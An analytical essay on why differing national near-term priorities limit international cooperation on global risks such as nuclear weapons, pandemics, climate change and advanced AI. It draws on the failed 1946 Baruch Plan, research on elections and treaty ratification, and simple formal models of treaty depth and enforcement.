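# Divergent National Short-Term Priorities and the Limits of International Cooperation on AI and Other Global Risks

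## Shared long-term risks and different national goals

International cooperation on global risks is the effort by governments to prevent harms that no country can prevent alone, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Avoiding these harms is a long-term global priority because the benefits come mostly later and are shared by many countries. Governments also have near-term priorities, such as growth, re-election or a technological lead, which they want to achieve within a few years even if they must give up other goals. These priorities differ from country to country, which limits how demanding an agreement can be. An early and well-documented case is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which failed within the year.

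### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb. By March a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the Commission, made the plan tougher and presented it on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for certain punishment of violators, which no Security Council veto could block. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey all uranium and thorium supplies. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system of control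 was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His draft treaty, as summarised in a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), required signatories to renounce the use and production of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. States would wait until the ban was in place to consider measures to make sure that everyone observed it, according to a US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *International Control*.

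On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

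Both governments said publicly that the world had to prevent atomic war, but each also had more immediate goals. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe an American elite that thought the country needed the bomb because its post-war forces would be too small to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. These officials also saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic leverage. Most were not looking more than a decade or so ahead, and they expected the United States to keep its lead for that long. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, had described the trade-off to President Truman before Baruch's appointment. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he assumed that civilization would some day need international control. The question for him was how long the country could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority" while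 it pursued its immediate aims at the peace talks.

Stalin wanted his own atomic bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

No single treaty could satisfy both governments, because disarmament and inspection had to come in some order, and every order favoured one of them. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would disclose its mines and plants early on, while the United States kept making bombs. Washington could then walk away, having learned a good deal and given up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. They quote the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, who objected at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards,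 American ignorance of its atomic science and of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both before committing itself. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would scrap its arsenal within three months and have no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. In February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko complained that continued bomb production served as a lever for political pressure on other nations, which is what some American officials hoped it would be.

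It is less clear how far American and Soviet leaders shared a fear of atomic war. Stalin does not appear to have much feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that American policymakers worried too little about a race they expected to win. The two countries had a real common interest in avoiding an arms race, but neither government ranked it above its short-term goal.

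Historians also give other explanations, including distrust. Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran had soured relations. The discovery of Soviet atomic espionage may have done so too, though historians disagree about how much it affected American policy. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked Truman to consider how things would look if Russia alone had the bomb and also had air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast.

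Inspection was a separate difficulty. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called it the basic issue and said Gromyko's proposal tended to obscure it. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, made the same objection, pointing out that thirty countries had signed a protocol in 1925 against gas and bacteria in war, but all the major states had continued to research and stockpile these weapons (*Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past). Yet inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have been open enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

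Confusion also played a part. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although critics pointed out that a veto would matter little once a great power had broken the treaty and the others were deciding whether to go to war. By mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating largely for propaganda, and the Soviets had similar motives. *The International Dimension*, a chapter in *Planet in Peril* (2022), more broadly blames a competitive world in which every nation fends for itself.

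Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. They add that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is thinly documented. The plan can therefore illustrate how conflicting near-term priorities block an agreement, but it does not prove that they would have blocked this one if governments had trusted each other and inspection had been easy.

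### Telling the causes of failure apart

Protection against a global disaster is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that did not help provide it. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects countries that contributed nothing to the campaign. Countries are therefore tempted to free-ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A country that burns as much coal as before still gains from its neighbours' cuts in emissions. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) says that individual nations invest too little in disaster prevention partly because it is a global public good.

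Free-riding is the standard explanation for weak cooperation, but distrust and differing priorities can be mistaken for it. Suppose a government refuses to join a treaty requiring costly safety measures in virus laboratories. It may be free-riding, hoping to benefit from other countries' safety measures without adopting its own. It may be willing to do its share but distrust the other countries because it cannot check that they are doing theirs. Or it may have different priorities. If it cares more about growing its biotechnology industry quickly, for example, it may lose more than it gains from the treaty even if every country joins and complies.

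The refusals look alike from outside, but they respond to different changes. A free-rider would sign if the treaty would collapse without it, because it could no longer benefit without contributing. A government that held back out of distrust would sign if every government could freely inspect every laboratory, but inspection would not bring in a free-rider that stays outside the treaty openly. A government that would still refuse under both conditions ranks its goals differently from the treaty's supporters, so even a guarantee that everyone else will contribute would not persuade it.

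Researchers cannot run these experiments on real governments, so they have to infer motives from what governments ask for. A free-rider is content for the treaty to go ahead without it. A distrustful government asks for inspectors and early warning, and one with other priorities tends to ask for later deadlines, a different order of steps, exemptions or compensation. These signs are imperfect because governments have reasons to disguise their motives. For example, a government that wants to keep a weapon may say that a ban is unverifiable because that sounds better.

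Free-riding in its usual form explains little of what happened in 1946. Neither power could stay outside a treaty and benefit from the other's restraint, because no treaty was possible without both of them. Each feared that the other would join and cheat secretly, which is a problem of distrust. A Soviet concession provides a partial test of whether distrust explains the deadlock. In November 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed. The deadlock continued, and three months later Gromyko was still demanding a prompt ban and the veto. This suggests that inspection was not the whole problem, although the Wilson Center essay cautions that Molotov and Stalin may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

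Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, which suggests that Soviet priorities were the obstacle. But he added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either, so Stalin might have acted differently facing a different opponent. Priorities and distrust probably both mattered, and each made the other worse. Moscow found inspection so hard to accept partly because secrecy was one of its few assets in the contest it cared about most.

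Governments can also differ in patience. Economists express patience as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth today. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit of 100 in twenty years at about 12 today, while one with a factor of 0.97 values it at about 54. Two governments can thus agree entirely about a danger and still disagree about what to sacrifice now to avoid it. Zaidi and Dafoe list policymakers radically more concerned with the long term among the distant changes that might have rescued international control.

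When governments disagree in this way, the agreement they reach may lack depth or participation. Depth is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that made the United States hand its bomb factories to an international authority would have been deep, while one that only asked it to publish what it already published would have been shallow. Participation is how many of the states that matter to a problem join the agreement. An atomic treaty with all ten of the states that voted for Baruch's proposals, but without the Soviet Union, would have left out one of the two countries whose arms race it was meant to prevent. States eventually created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay on the lessons for superintelligent AI, describes as a much weaker body built on partial measures.

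The mix of causes is likely to be different for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology, mainly in private hands, while the commercial value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s. They see no obvious point at which more AI stops bringing strategic advantage, whereas nuclear weapons reach that point once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. Both features strengthen the near-term reasons for holding back from an agreement. Verification also looks harder for AI, which leaves more room for distrust. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946.

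### When different priorities help

Different priorities are not in themselves an obstacle to cooperation, and trade depends on them. A country with oil but little farmland and a country with grain but no oil can both gain by trading, because each gives up something it values less than what it gets. If they had the same goods and valued them alike, they would have little reason to trade.

Different national goals obstruct agreement when governments negotiate one issue alone and every party can refuse. Terms that suit one government better often suit another worse, and there is nothing else to offer the loser. Unlike a majority within a country, a majority of sovereign states usually cannot bind those it outvotes, as the ten governments that voted for Baruch's proposals found. An agreement can therefore go only as far as the least willing of the necessary parties will accept (a later section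 gives the formal conditions).

There are two broad ways to loosen that limit. Common-priority building is deliberate work to make governments rank the same long-term goal higher, as when scientists from rival countries jointly assess a pandemic threat and persuade both governments to spend more on preventing it. Issue linkage means negotiating or enforcing two or more issues together, so that the outcome on one depends on the others. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an introduction to international relations theory, gives the example of two states that tie arms reduction to trade, so that if one breaks its promise to limit arms, the other raises tariffs on its goods. Linkage can make different priorities a reason to agree, since each side can concede on the issue it cares less about. It helps much less where both sides want the same scarce thing, such as a lead over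 the other.

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could, in theory, have traded cuts in Soviet forces for the elimination of American atomic bombs. The United States valued its bombs partly as an answer to the Soviet army, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone. Several officials came close to this idea. Baruch had wanted general disarmament in his plan, and Smith suggested offering talks on all weapons of war, chiefly to recover the moral initiative. In October Molotov tied the atomic ban to general arms reduction. But Stalin told him to keep inspection of arms reductions separate from inspection of atomic energy, arguing that the first would be temporary and the second permanent. That December the General Assembly passed a resolution setting out principles for reducing all kinds of armaments, but it did not include an exchange of armies for bombs.

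## Why governments put near-term goals first

Governments usually accept that a distant danger matters, but they often endorse the goal of averting it and then give that goal up piece by piece, because each step towards it hurts someone now. *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2009) describes how this happens with climate change. An overall target for cutting emissions usually has wider support than the taxes and closures needed to reach it. Once a government turns to those measures, the ministries of energy, industry and agriculture judge each one by its effect on their own sector. Ministers drop some measures to save others, and those that survive fall short of the target.

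The measures that governments drop tend to impose costs on a few and benefit many. A carbon tax costs a coal company a great deal, and the company knows this in advance. The benefits go to billions of people, many not yet born, who each gain a little and cannot tell how much. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to organise than the beneficiaries do. Fossil fuel producers either pass the costs on to consumers or lobby to stop the policy, according to the British Academy paper *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*. Slowing AI development would also impose early costs on a few identifiable firms.

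Public attention does little to correct the imbalance. Hovi and colleagues cite Anthony Downs, who argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem fades when most people do not suffer from it daily and solving it would take large changes in behaviour. This applies even more to a pandemic that has not yet begun than to climate change.

Governments do sometimes pursue long-term goals, and this is much easier when it also makes money for an organised group in the near term. When governments phased out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, companies that were ahead in developing substitutes stood to gain from the ban.

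### Time inconsistency

A government could resist every lobby and still fail to carry out a long-term plan because of time inconsistency, which means that the best plan for a future period stops being the best choice when that period arrives. Hovi and colleagues give the example of someone who takes up regular exercise, convinced that it will improve their health. One evening it is snowing, or there is a concert, and skipping the session is the better choice because missing one will make almost no difference. But the same reasoning applies to the next session, and eventually the health benefits are lost.

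This person values the long-term benefit and still loses it, unlike a very impatient person, who would never have started the programme.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government's short-term incentives do more harm when other people anticipate them. Suppose a government promises low inflation so that unions will accept modest wage rises. Once the unions have signed, a little surprise inflation would reduce unemployment, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Unions that expect this will not accept modest rises. Similarly, a government might promise a high carbon tax in fifteen years to persuade firms to build clean power stations now. If the firms expect a later government to cancel the tax, they will not build them, which will make the tax more painful to introduce.

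Hovi and colleagues argue that poverty, financial crises and epidemics would keep giving even a single world government reasons to postpone climate spending. Free-riding and distrust between countries could not explain that delay, because a world government would have no other countries to deal with.

The usual remedy is to make the plan hard to reverse. A government can favour investments that nobody would later want to undo, or it can hand decisions to an independent body, as many countries have done with central banks. In 2008 Britain created a climate committee to propose multi-year emissions limits leading to an 80 per cent cut by 2050, although Hovi and colleagues noted that the country could still leave major cuts until the end. Governments have generally delegated far less authority over climate than over monetary policy. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) point out in *The Enduring Credibility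 Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* that even the European Union has never created an autonomous regulator for climate or the environment.

### Two-level games

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with other governments at one table, and the legislators, ministries, interest groups and advisers whose support the leader needs at home sit at the other. Putnam called the set of all agreements that a country's domestic groups would approve its win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap, and anything that shrinks a win-set, such as a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, makes an overlap less likely.

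Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter committed the United States to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, which would reduce its oil imports. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government already wanted what the other countries were asking for. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public but privately favoured the stimulus. Foreign pressure gave these minorities enough influence to win, but Putnam doubts that the pressure would have worked without them.

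Carter's part of the bargain also shows how elections can affect when a leader keeps a promise. His domestic advisers opposed freeing oil prices, and in April 1979 he chose to raise American prices gradually, so that they would reach world levels only by October 1981. This delayed the politically risky step until after the 1980 presidential election. He still kept most of his promise, even though Germany and Japan had already carried out theirs and could not take them back.

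A government may also break an agreement because it cannot win domestic approval, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Foreign governments may struggle to distinguish this from deliberate cheating, since a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature. Inspections that confirm a country is complying today cannot show whether its parliament will fund compliance next year.

Domestic constraints can also help a government in bargaining. During the Panama Canal talks, American negotiators repeatedly warned Panama that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Governments therefore have a reason to exaggerate these constraints, and a government's claim that voters would never accept a deal does not prove that they would reject it.

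Leaders can try to widen the range of international agreements that would win approval at home. *Side-payments versus security cards* (1993) examines two ways to overcome domestic opposition to economic agreements: compensating opponents, or presenting the agreement as a matter of national security.

### What happens as elections approach

If re-election is a near-term priority, politicians should behave differently as an election gets closer. The United States Senate offers a good test because senators serve six-year terms and about a third of them face election every two years. So on any vote, some senators are close to an election and others are years away, for reasons unrelated to the bill.

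Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi used this feature in *Policymakers’ Horizon and Trade Reforms* (2014) to study 29 votes on trade liberalisation between 1973 and 2005. Like many long-term policies, freer trade has widely shared gains and losses that fall on particular industries. Senators in the last two years of their terms were 8.1 percentage points less likely to vote for liberalisation than those in the first two, while senators in the middle two years hardly differed from those in the first two. Conconi and colleagues describe the effect as around 10 percentage points, but that figure is 8.1 divided by 0.84, the average predicted probability of a yes vote, which makes it a relative fall of about 10 per cent.

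They also compared each senator's votes at different times and found a drop of about 9 percentage points. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted for all four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and against both in the last two. House members, who face election every two years, supported trade less than senators did overall, but did not differ significantly from senators whose terms were about to end.

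The effect disappeared among senators who were retiring or held very safe seats, which suggests that the wish for re-election caused it. This check is less secure than the main result because safe seats made up only about 5 per cent of the observations. The effect also rarely changed the outcome, since all but one of the reforms passed. Still, it shows that elections shift some votes, which could matter a great deal for a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate.

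Elections also seem to affect when countries join environmental treaties. In *When does cooperation win and why?*, Cazals and Sauquet (2013) used the exact dates of elections and ratifications, covering 98 countries and 48 global agreements between 1976 and 1999, to estimate how a country's chance of ratifying changed before and after an election. They expected leaders in rich countries to wait until after an election, when angry industries could do them less harm. They expected leaders in developing countries to ratify before an election, because treaties often required less of these countries and could bring aid or technology that leaders would like to show voters.

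The published version, *How do elections affect international cooperation?*, covers 41 agreements and reports substantial cycles in ratification around elections. The prediction about developing countries is useful because it implies that elections give governments a reason to bring forward popular measures, which can include joining a treaty. However, the study concerns the timing of ratification, and a year's delay matters much less than a decision never to ratify.

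### A climate game with delayed rewards

Votes and ratifications involve many pressures at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of delay. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) studied this effect in an experiment, *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Group members could contribute money towards a shared target or keep it. If the group missed the target, they would probably lose an additional sum. Anyone who kept money received it immediately, but the reward for reaching the target came later, as Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* explains. Some groups would receive the reward the next day and others after seven weeks. For a third set of groups, the experimenters would spend the money on planting trees, which would benefit many other people over several decades.

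Seven of the ten groups with a next-day reward reached the target, but none of the eleven tree-planting groups did. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect.

Jacquet and colleagues conclude that climate negotiations are unlikely to succeed if countries can make short-term gains only by defecting, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The tree-planting reward came later than the others and also went mostly to strangers, so cooperation may have collapsed as much from indifference to other people as from impatience. The seven-week groups are a better test of delay alone, and the effect there was modest. Still, the benefits of addressing real long-term problems usually both come late and go mostly to other people.

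### Free-riding or domestic conflict?

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure to act on climate change comes from this kind of domestic politics and how much from free-riding. Earlier work focused mainly on free-riding. Sprinz and Tørstad reviewed 72 articles published between 2009 and 2025 and found that attention has since moved towards conflict within countries between those who would gain and those who would lose from cutting emissions.

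Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty exists to prevent free-riding. In their view, the balance of power between domestic groups is enough to explain why a country with a strong coal industry does little while one with a strong clean-energy industry does more. This matters in practice because treaty enforcement would address free-riding, but a government blocked by its coal regions needs a way to compensate them.

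Some of the work that Sprinz and Tørstad review fits this view. Bolet and colleagues found that Spanish coal workers voted for a government that closed their industry under an agreement to help those affected. In Milan, Colantone and colleagues found that people affected by a ban on polluting cars, who received no compensation, shifted towards the populist party Lega. These studies show that voters respond to who pays, but not that either country would have adopted a more ambitious national policy if it had compensated more people.

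Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that the behaviour Aklin and Mildenberger describe does not count against the free-riding account. In the simplest model of free-riding, each government does little regardless of what the others do, because it pays the full cost of its own cuts and receives only a small part of the benefit. Governments that ignore one another's policies are therefore behaving as the model predicts.

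The two explanations can overlap. Most of the benefit from one country's emission cuts goes to foreigners, who cannot vote there, so free-riding may partly explain why supporters of climate policy are weak at home. Domestic opposition can also depend on what other countries do. Genovese found that high-emitting industries were more hostile to international climate cooperation if they were heavily exposed to trade, because they feared losing business to foreign competitors. When the United States declined to join the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, its objections included the expected damage to its economy and the lack of targets for developing countries. Either industry pressure or free-riding could explain both objections.

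To separate the effects of domestic conflict from those of free-riding or distrust, researchers would need cases in which one changes and the other does not. If a country adopted deeper national cuts after compensating its coal regions, while other countries' policies stayed the same, domestic conflict was probably the main obstacle. If governments that had refused to act alone accepted the same cuts under a treaty that took effect only when every large emitter joined, free-riding or distrust would be the better explanation. Researchers could also compare large and small countries with similar industries and politics. A large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts, so free-riding implies that it should do more. Real cases seldom isolate one cause, because governments choose which treaties to join and write them to suit their domestic supporters. Present evidence gives good reason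 to think that domestic conflict limits climate policy, but much less reason to dismiss free-riding.

### Why politicians sign weak treaties

Domestic politics may also explain why so many treaties are weak. Democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements in recent decades, and most specify no sanctions for countries that break them, according to the AMSE seminar abstract *Bard Harstad*. The economists Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad explain this by a treaty's effect on the next election.

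An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose that complying with a treaty would cost a country 10. A green party values the environmental benefit at 8, a brown party at 4 and the typical voter at 6. If the country breaks the treaty, it pays a penalty. Each party would comply only if the benefit and the avoided penalty together exceed 10, and the voter applies the same test.

| Penalty for breaking the treaty | Green party in office | Brown party in office | Typical voter prefers |
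|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaking it |
| 3 | Complies | Breaks it | Breaking it |
| 5 | Complies | Breaks it | Complying |
| 7 | Complies | Complies | Complying |

If the penalty for breaking the treaty is zero or 7, both parties would do the same thing in office, so voters have no reason to choose between them over the treaty. A penalty in between makes compliance an election issue. A green government gains by negotiating a penalty of 5, because the voter then wants the treaty kept and only the green party would keep it. A brown government prefers a penalty of 3, because the voter then agrees with the brown party that the treaty should be broken. Both governments therefore sign treaties that a later government may break, even if a stronger treaty would serve the country better.

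Battaglini and Harstad's model implies that treaties could be weak even if no foreign government objected. It requires political parties that differ on the issue and voters who care about it, which is more plausible for climate change than for, say, the safety rules of virus laboratories. The usual explanation is that strong enforcement fails because some country refuses to accept it. In line with that explanation, Hovi and colleagues report that Australia, Japan and Russia, which foresaw that they might miss their Kyoto targets, were among the least eager for tough penalties.

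Fear of losing office can also lead a government to adopt stronger policies. In a model by Johannes Urpelainen, which Sprinz and Tørstad describe, a green government does more when it expects a brown successor than when it expects to stay in office, because it wants to achieve as much as possible before it leaves.

### Do autocracies look further ahead?

Autocrats also face short-term pressure, because they have rivals and need the support of people who can remove them. Not facing elections might let them plan for longer, since they could accept losses now and expect to be in power when the benefits arrive. But Stalin had no election to win and still put getting the bomb ahead of avoiding an arms race. Putnam observes that approval at home need not be democratic. For example, in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a treaty to limit navies.

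The evidence on climate policy does not favour autocracies overall. Democracies on average adopt more measures to reduce emissions and make stronger commitments to international treaties, according to research by Lindvall and Karlsson that Sprinz and Tørstad cite. The evidence on environmental outcomes is more mixed. Sanford found more deforestation where elections were competitive, which fits the idea that politicians give voters benefits now at the expense of the future. Von Stein found that civil liberties were associated with better environmental outcomes and free and fair elections with worse ones, so some parts of democracy may help the environment while others harm it.

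Leaders who no longer face re-election are not reliably more cooperative. Retiring American senators did not turn against trade as their terms ended, but Dilorenzo and Stone found that democratic leaders facing binding term limits tended to sign fewer international environmental agreements. One possible reason is that departing leaders will not be in office to take credit for the results.

These studies measure policies and outcomes, and a government may have a weak climate policy for reasons unrelated to its time horizon. Mahdavi and colleagues examined fuel taxes and subsidies in 157 countries and found that changes over time were more closely related to governments' need for revenue than to regime type. An autocrat who relies on cheap fuel to prevent unrest, or on oil income to pay the army, has a near-term priority as pressing as an election.

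## How different priorities limit what states can agree

A small invented model shows how these domestic pressures limit what governments can agree on, and why they may not reach the agreement with the largest total benefit.

### Two states and one treaty

Suppose that two states, A and B, are negotiating common safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The depth of the agreement, d, measures how strict the rules are. At a depth of zero, both states carry on as before. Each state's gain from the agreement is:

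gain = w × b × d − k × d² / 2

Here b is the benefit from each unit of depth, w is the weight the state gives to the long-term risk, and k is the near-term cost of complying. The benefit grows in proportion to depth, but the cost grows with the square of depth because governments start with the cheapest measures. Requiring laboratories to report accidents costs little, while closing half of them would cost a great deal.

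In this example, b is 10 for both states. A gives the risk a weight of 0.6 and has a cost of 1, so its gain is 6d − d²/2. B, which is trying to build a biotechnology industry, gives the risk a weight of only 0.2 and has a cost of 2, so its gain is 2d − d². A prefers a depth of 6 and would accept anything up to 12, where its gain falls to zero. B prefers a depth of 1 and would accept anything up to 2.

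| Depth | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.67 | 12.44 | −1.78 | 10.67 |
| 6 | 18 | −24 | −6 |

A government signs an agreement only if it expects to be at least as well off with it as without it. This is the participation condition, and only depths up to 2 meet it for both states. If both states would also comply at these depths, then these depths make up the feasible set, which contains all the agreements that every needed party would accept and keep.

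If an agreement's depth is below 1, stricter rules would make both states better off. Between 1 and 2, stricter rules help A and hurt B. The depths from 1 to 2 are therefore the frontier of feasible cooperation, where neither state can do better without making the other worse off.

The joint gain is largest at a depth of about 2.67, but B refuses because it would lose about 1.78 there. Free-riding and distrust don't explain the refusal, because both states would have to apply the same rules and B would refuse even if it were certain that A would comply.

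In this example, the best agreement fails because concern is spread unevenly between the two states, not because they care too little in total. If both gave the risk a weight of 0.4, their combined concern would be the same as before, and the joint gain would still be largest at a depth of 2.67. But B would gain 3.56 at that depth and would sign.

### Paying the reluctant state or changing its priorities

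A could reach a depth of 2.67 by offering B a side payment, which is money, technology or another benefit that makes an agreement worth joining. B needs at least 1.78 to accept. If A could get a depth of 2 without paying, it would pay at most 2.44, which is how much more it gains at 2.67. The range is narrow, and the payment adds only 0.67 to the joint gain, so the cost of negotiating it could easily exceed the benefit.

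The other way is to raise the weight B gives to the risk, for instance through a joint scientific assessment. If B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the greatest depth it will accept rises from 2 to 3. The depth with the largest joint gain also moves to 3, so B would now accept the best agreement. But it would only just accept, because its gain at that depth is zero, and it would still prefer 1.5.

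A payment does not change B's priorities, so B may stop complying when the money stops. A higher weight needs no continuing payment, but a new government may reverse it.

Cheaper compliance can have a similar effect to a change in priorities. If safer equipment halved B's cost, the greatest depth B would accept and the best joint depth would both move to 4, even though B cared no more about pandemics than before.

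### Whether states keep the agreement

A treaty that every state would sign may still fail because some would break it. For a treaty to be enforceable, each party must lose more in future by cheating than it gains now. Theorists usually study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, a state does better by cheating whatever the other state does, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat.

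Let T, for temptation, be what a state gets in a period when it cheats and the other complies. R, for reward, is what each gets when both comply, and P, for punishment, is what each gets when both cheat. Suppose that once one state cheats, both stop complying for good. A state that complies receives R in every period. A state that cheats receives T once and P in every period afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

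discount factor ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1 under a shallow treaty, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Under a deeper treaty with payoffs of 8, 4 and 1, it is 4/7, or about 0.57. A state with a discount factor of 0.55 keeps the shallow treaty, because complying is worth 6.67 in total and cheating 6.22. It breaks the deep one, because complying is worth 8.89 and cheating 9.22. Two such states would both be better off if they kept the deep treaty, but neither has reason to believe the other would keep it.

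Deeper agreements are not always harder to keep. In this example, the extra depth raised the temptation by 3 and the reward by only 1. If the reward had risen to 6, the threshold would have fallen to about 0.29. Depth makes an agreement harder to keep when the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from mutual compliance, which is likely when the last few measures are very expensive.

Faster detection can make up for impatience. The discount factor in the formula covers one period, the time a state can cheat before the other finds out and responds. A state with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 has a factor of about 0.59 over five years and 0.53 over six. It would keep the deep treaty if inspectors could catch cheating within five years, but not if they needed six.

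The formula assumes that the injured state would stop complying. This may be hard to believe if that state cares a lot about the danger, because it would be giving up its own protection.

### The least enthusiastic party

In 1980, Arild Underdal named the limit in the depth model the law of the least ambitious programme. It applies where every significant party must agree and the parties consider a measure only on its own merits. Collective action will then be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party", as Hovi and Sprinz quote him in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*.

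In the depth model, B is the least enthusiastic party, so the law rules out any agreement deeper than 2. The law does not predict where between 1 and 2 the two states will settle, and it assumes that states care only about their own gains and losses. Underdal recognised that arguments, side payments and political pressure could change a reluctant party's position.

In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law to parties that an agreement needs. A state that stays out may be unable to stop the others. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, took effect even though the United States rejected it. States that go ahead without a reluctant country can make a more demanding agreement, but it covers less of the problem.

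The law also depends on a rule of unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental arrangements in which unanimity or consensus accounted for 47 per cent of the formal decision rules and 79 per cent of those in actual use. But under the treaty on trade in endangered species, two-thirds of the countries voting can ban trade in a species, even if the least enthusiastic members object. In the late 1980s, reluctant countries held up a European Community agreement on catalytic converters for small cars. The members reached an ambitious agreement after the decision rule changed from unanimity to majority voting.

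Even a unanimity rule can favour the more ambitious side once an agreement exists, because its supporters can then veto changes to it. In 1990 any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions against Iraq. Once the Council had imposed them, lifting them required nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place. Similarly, at a conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain proposed limits on the powers of the European Court of Justice but could not get the unanimous support it needed. Supporters of a treaty therefore have a reason to act while reluctant governments are briefly willing, and those governments have a reason to be careful about what they sign.

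The order of voting can matter too. Suppose A and B vote separately on safety rules with depths of 1.5 and 1, and each proposal needs both votes. B prefers 1 but would rather have 1.5 than nothing. If they vote on 1.5 first, B can reject it, knowing A will then accept 1. If 1 comes first, A can reject it, knowing B will then accept 1.5. Rejecting the first proposal works only if neither state can bring back a proposal it has rejected, which is hard to guarantee among sovereign governments.

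A government may also decline to use its veto. In the 1980s, Britain could have blocked a European Community directive on pollution from large power plants because it needed unanimous approval. Other members isolated Britain by compensating the countries that had sided with it, and Britain then made concessions. The law describes a common obstacle to cooperation, but the outcome depends on the voting rules and on what happens if talks fail.

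### The fight over terms

Much research on cooperation looks to poor information or monitoring to explain why states miss gains that both could have had. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that the main difficulty in global communications was instead that states disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that cannot be changed to benefit one state without hurting another.

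According to Krasner, the relative power of the states largely decided these disputes. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. They created no common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased. No state could allocate radio frequencies alone, so governments agreed on rules for doing it. When new technologies later changed who had power, governments fought over those rules again. All the states were better off with rules than without them, but better information could not settle who should get the more favorable terms.

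In the depth model, this is the dispute over whether to settle on a depth of 1 or 2. If A can pay B freely, both can do better at a depth of 2.67, and power affects only the size of the payment. Power affects the depth when A cannot pay B freely.

### Bargaining first, then enforcement

States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) shows that these two problems affect each other. He argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves both, whereas earlier theorists tended to treat an issue as either a dispute over terms or a problem of cheating.

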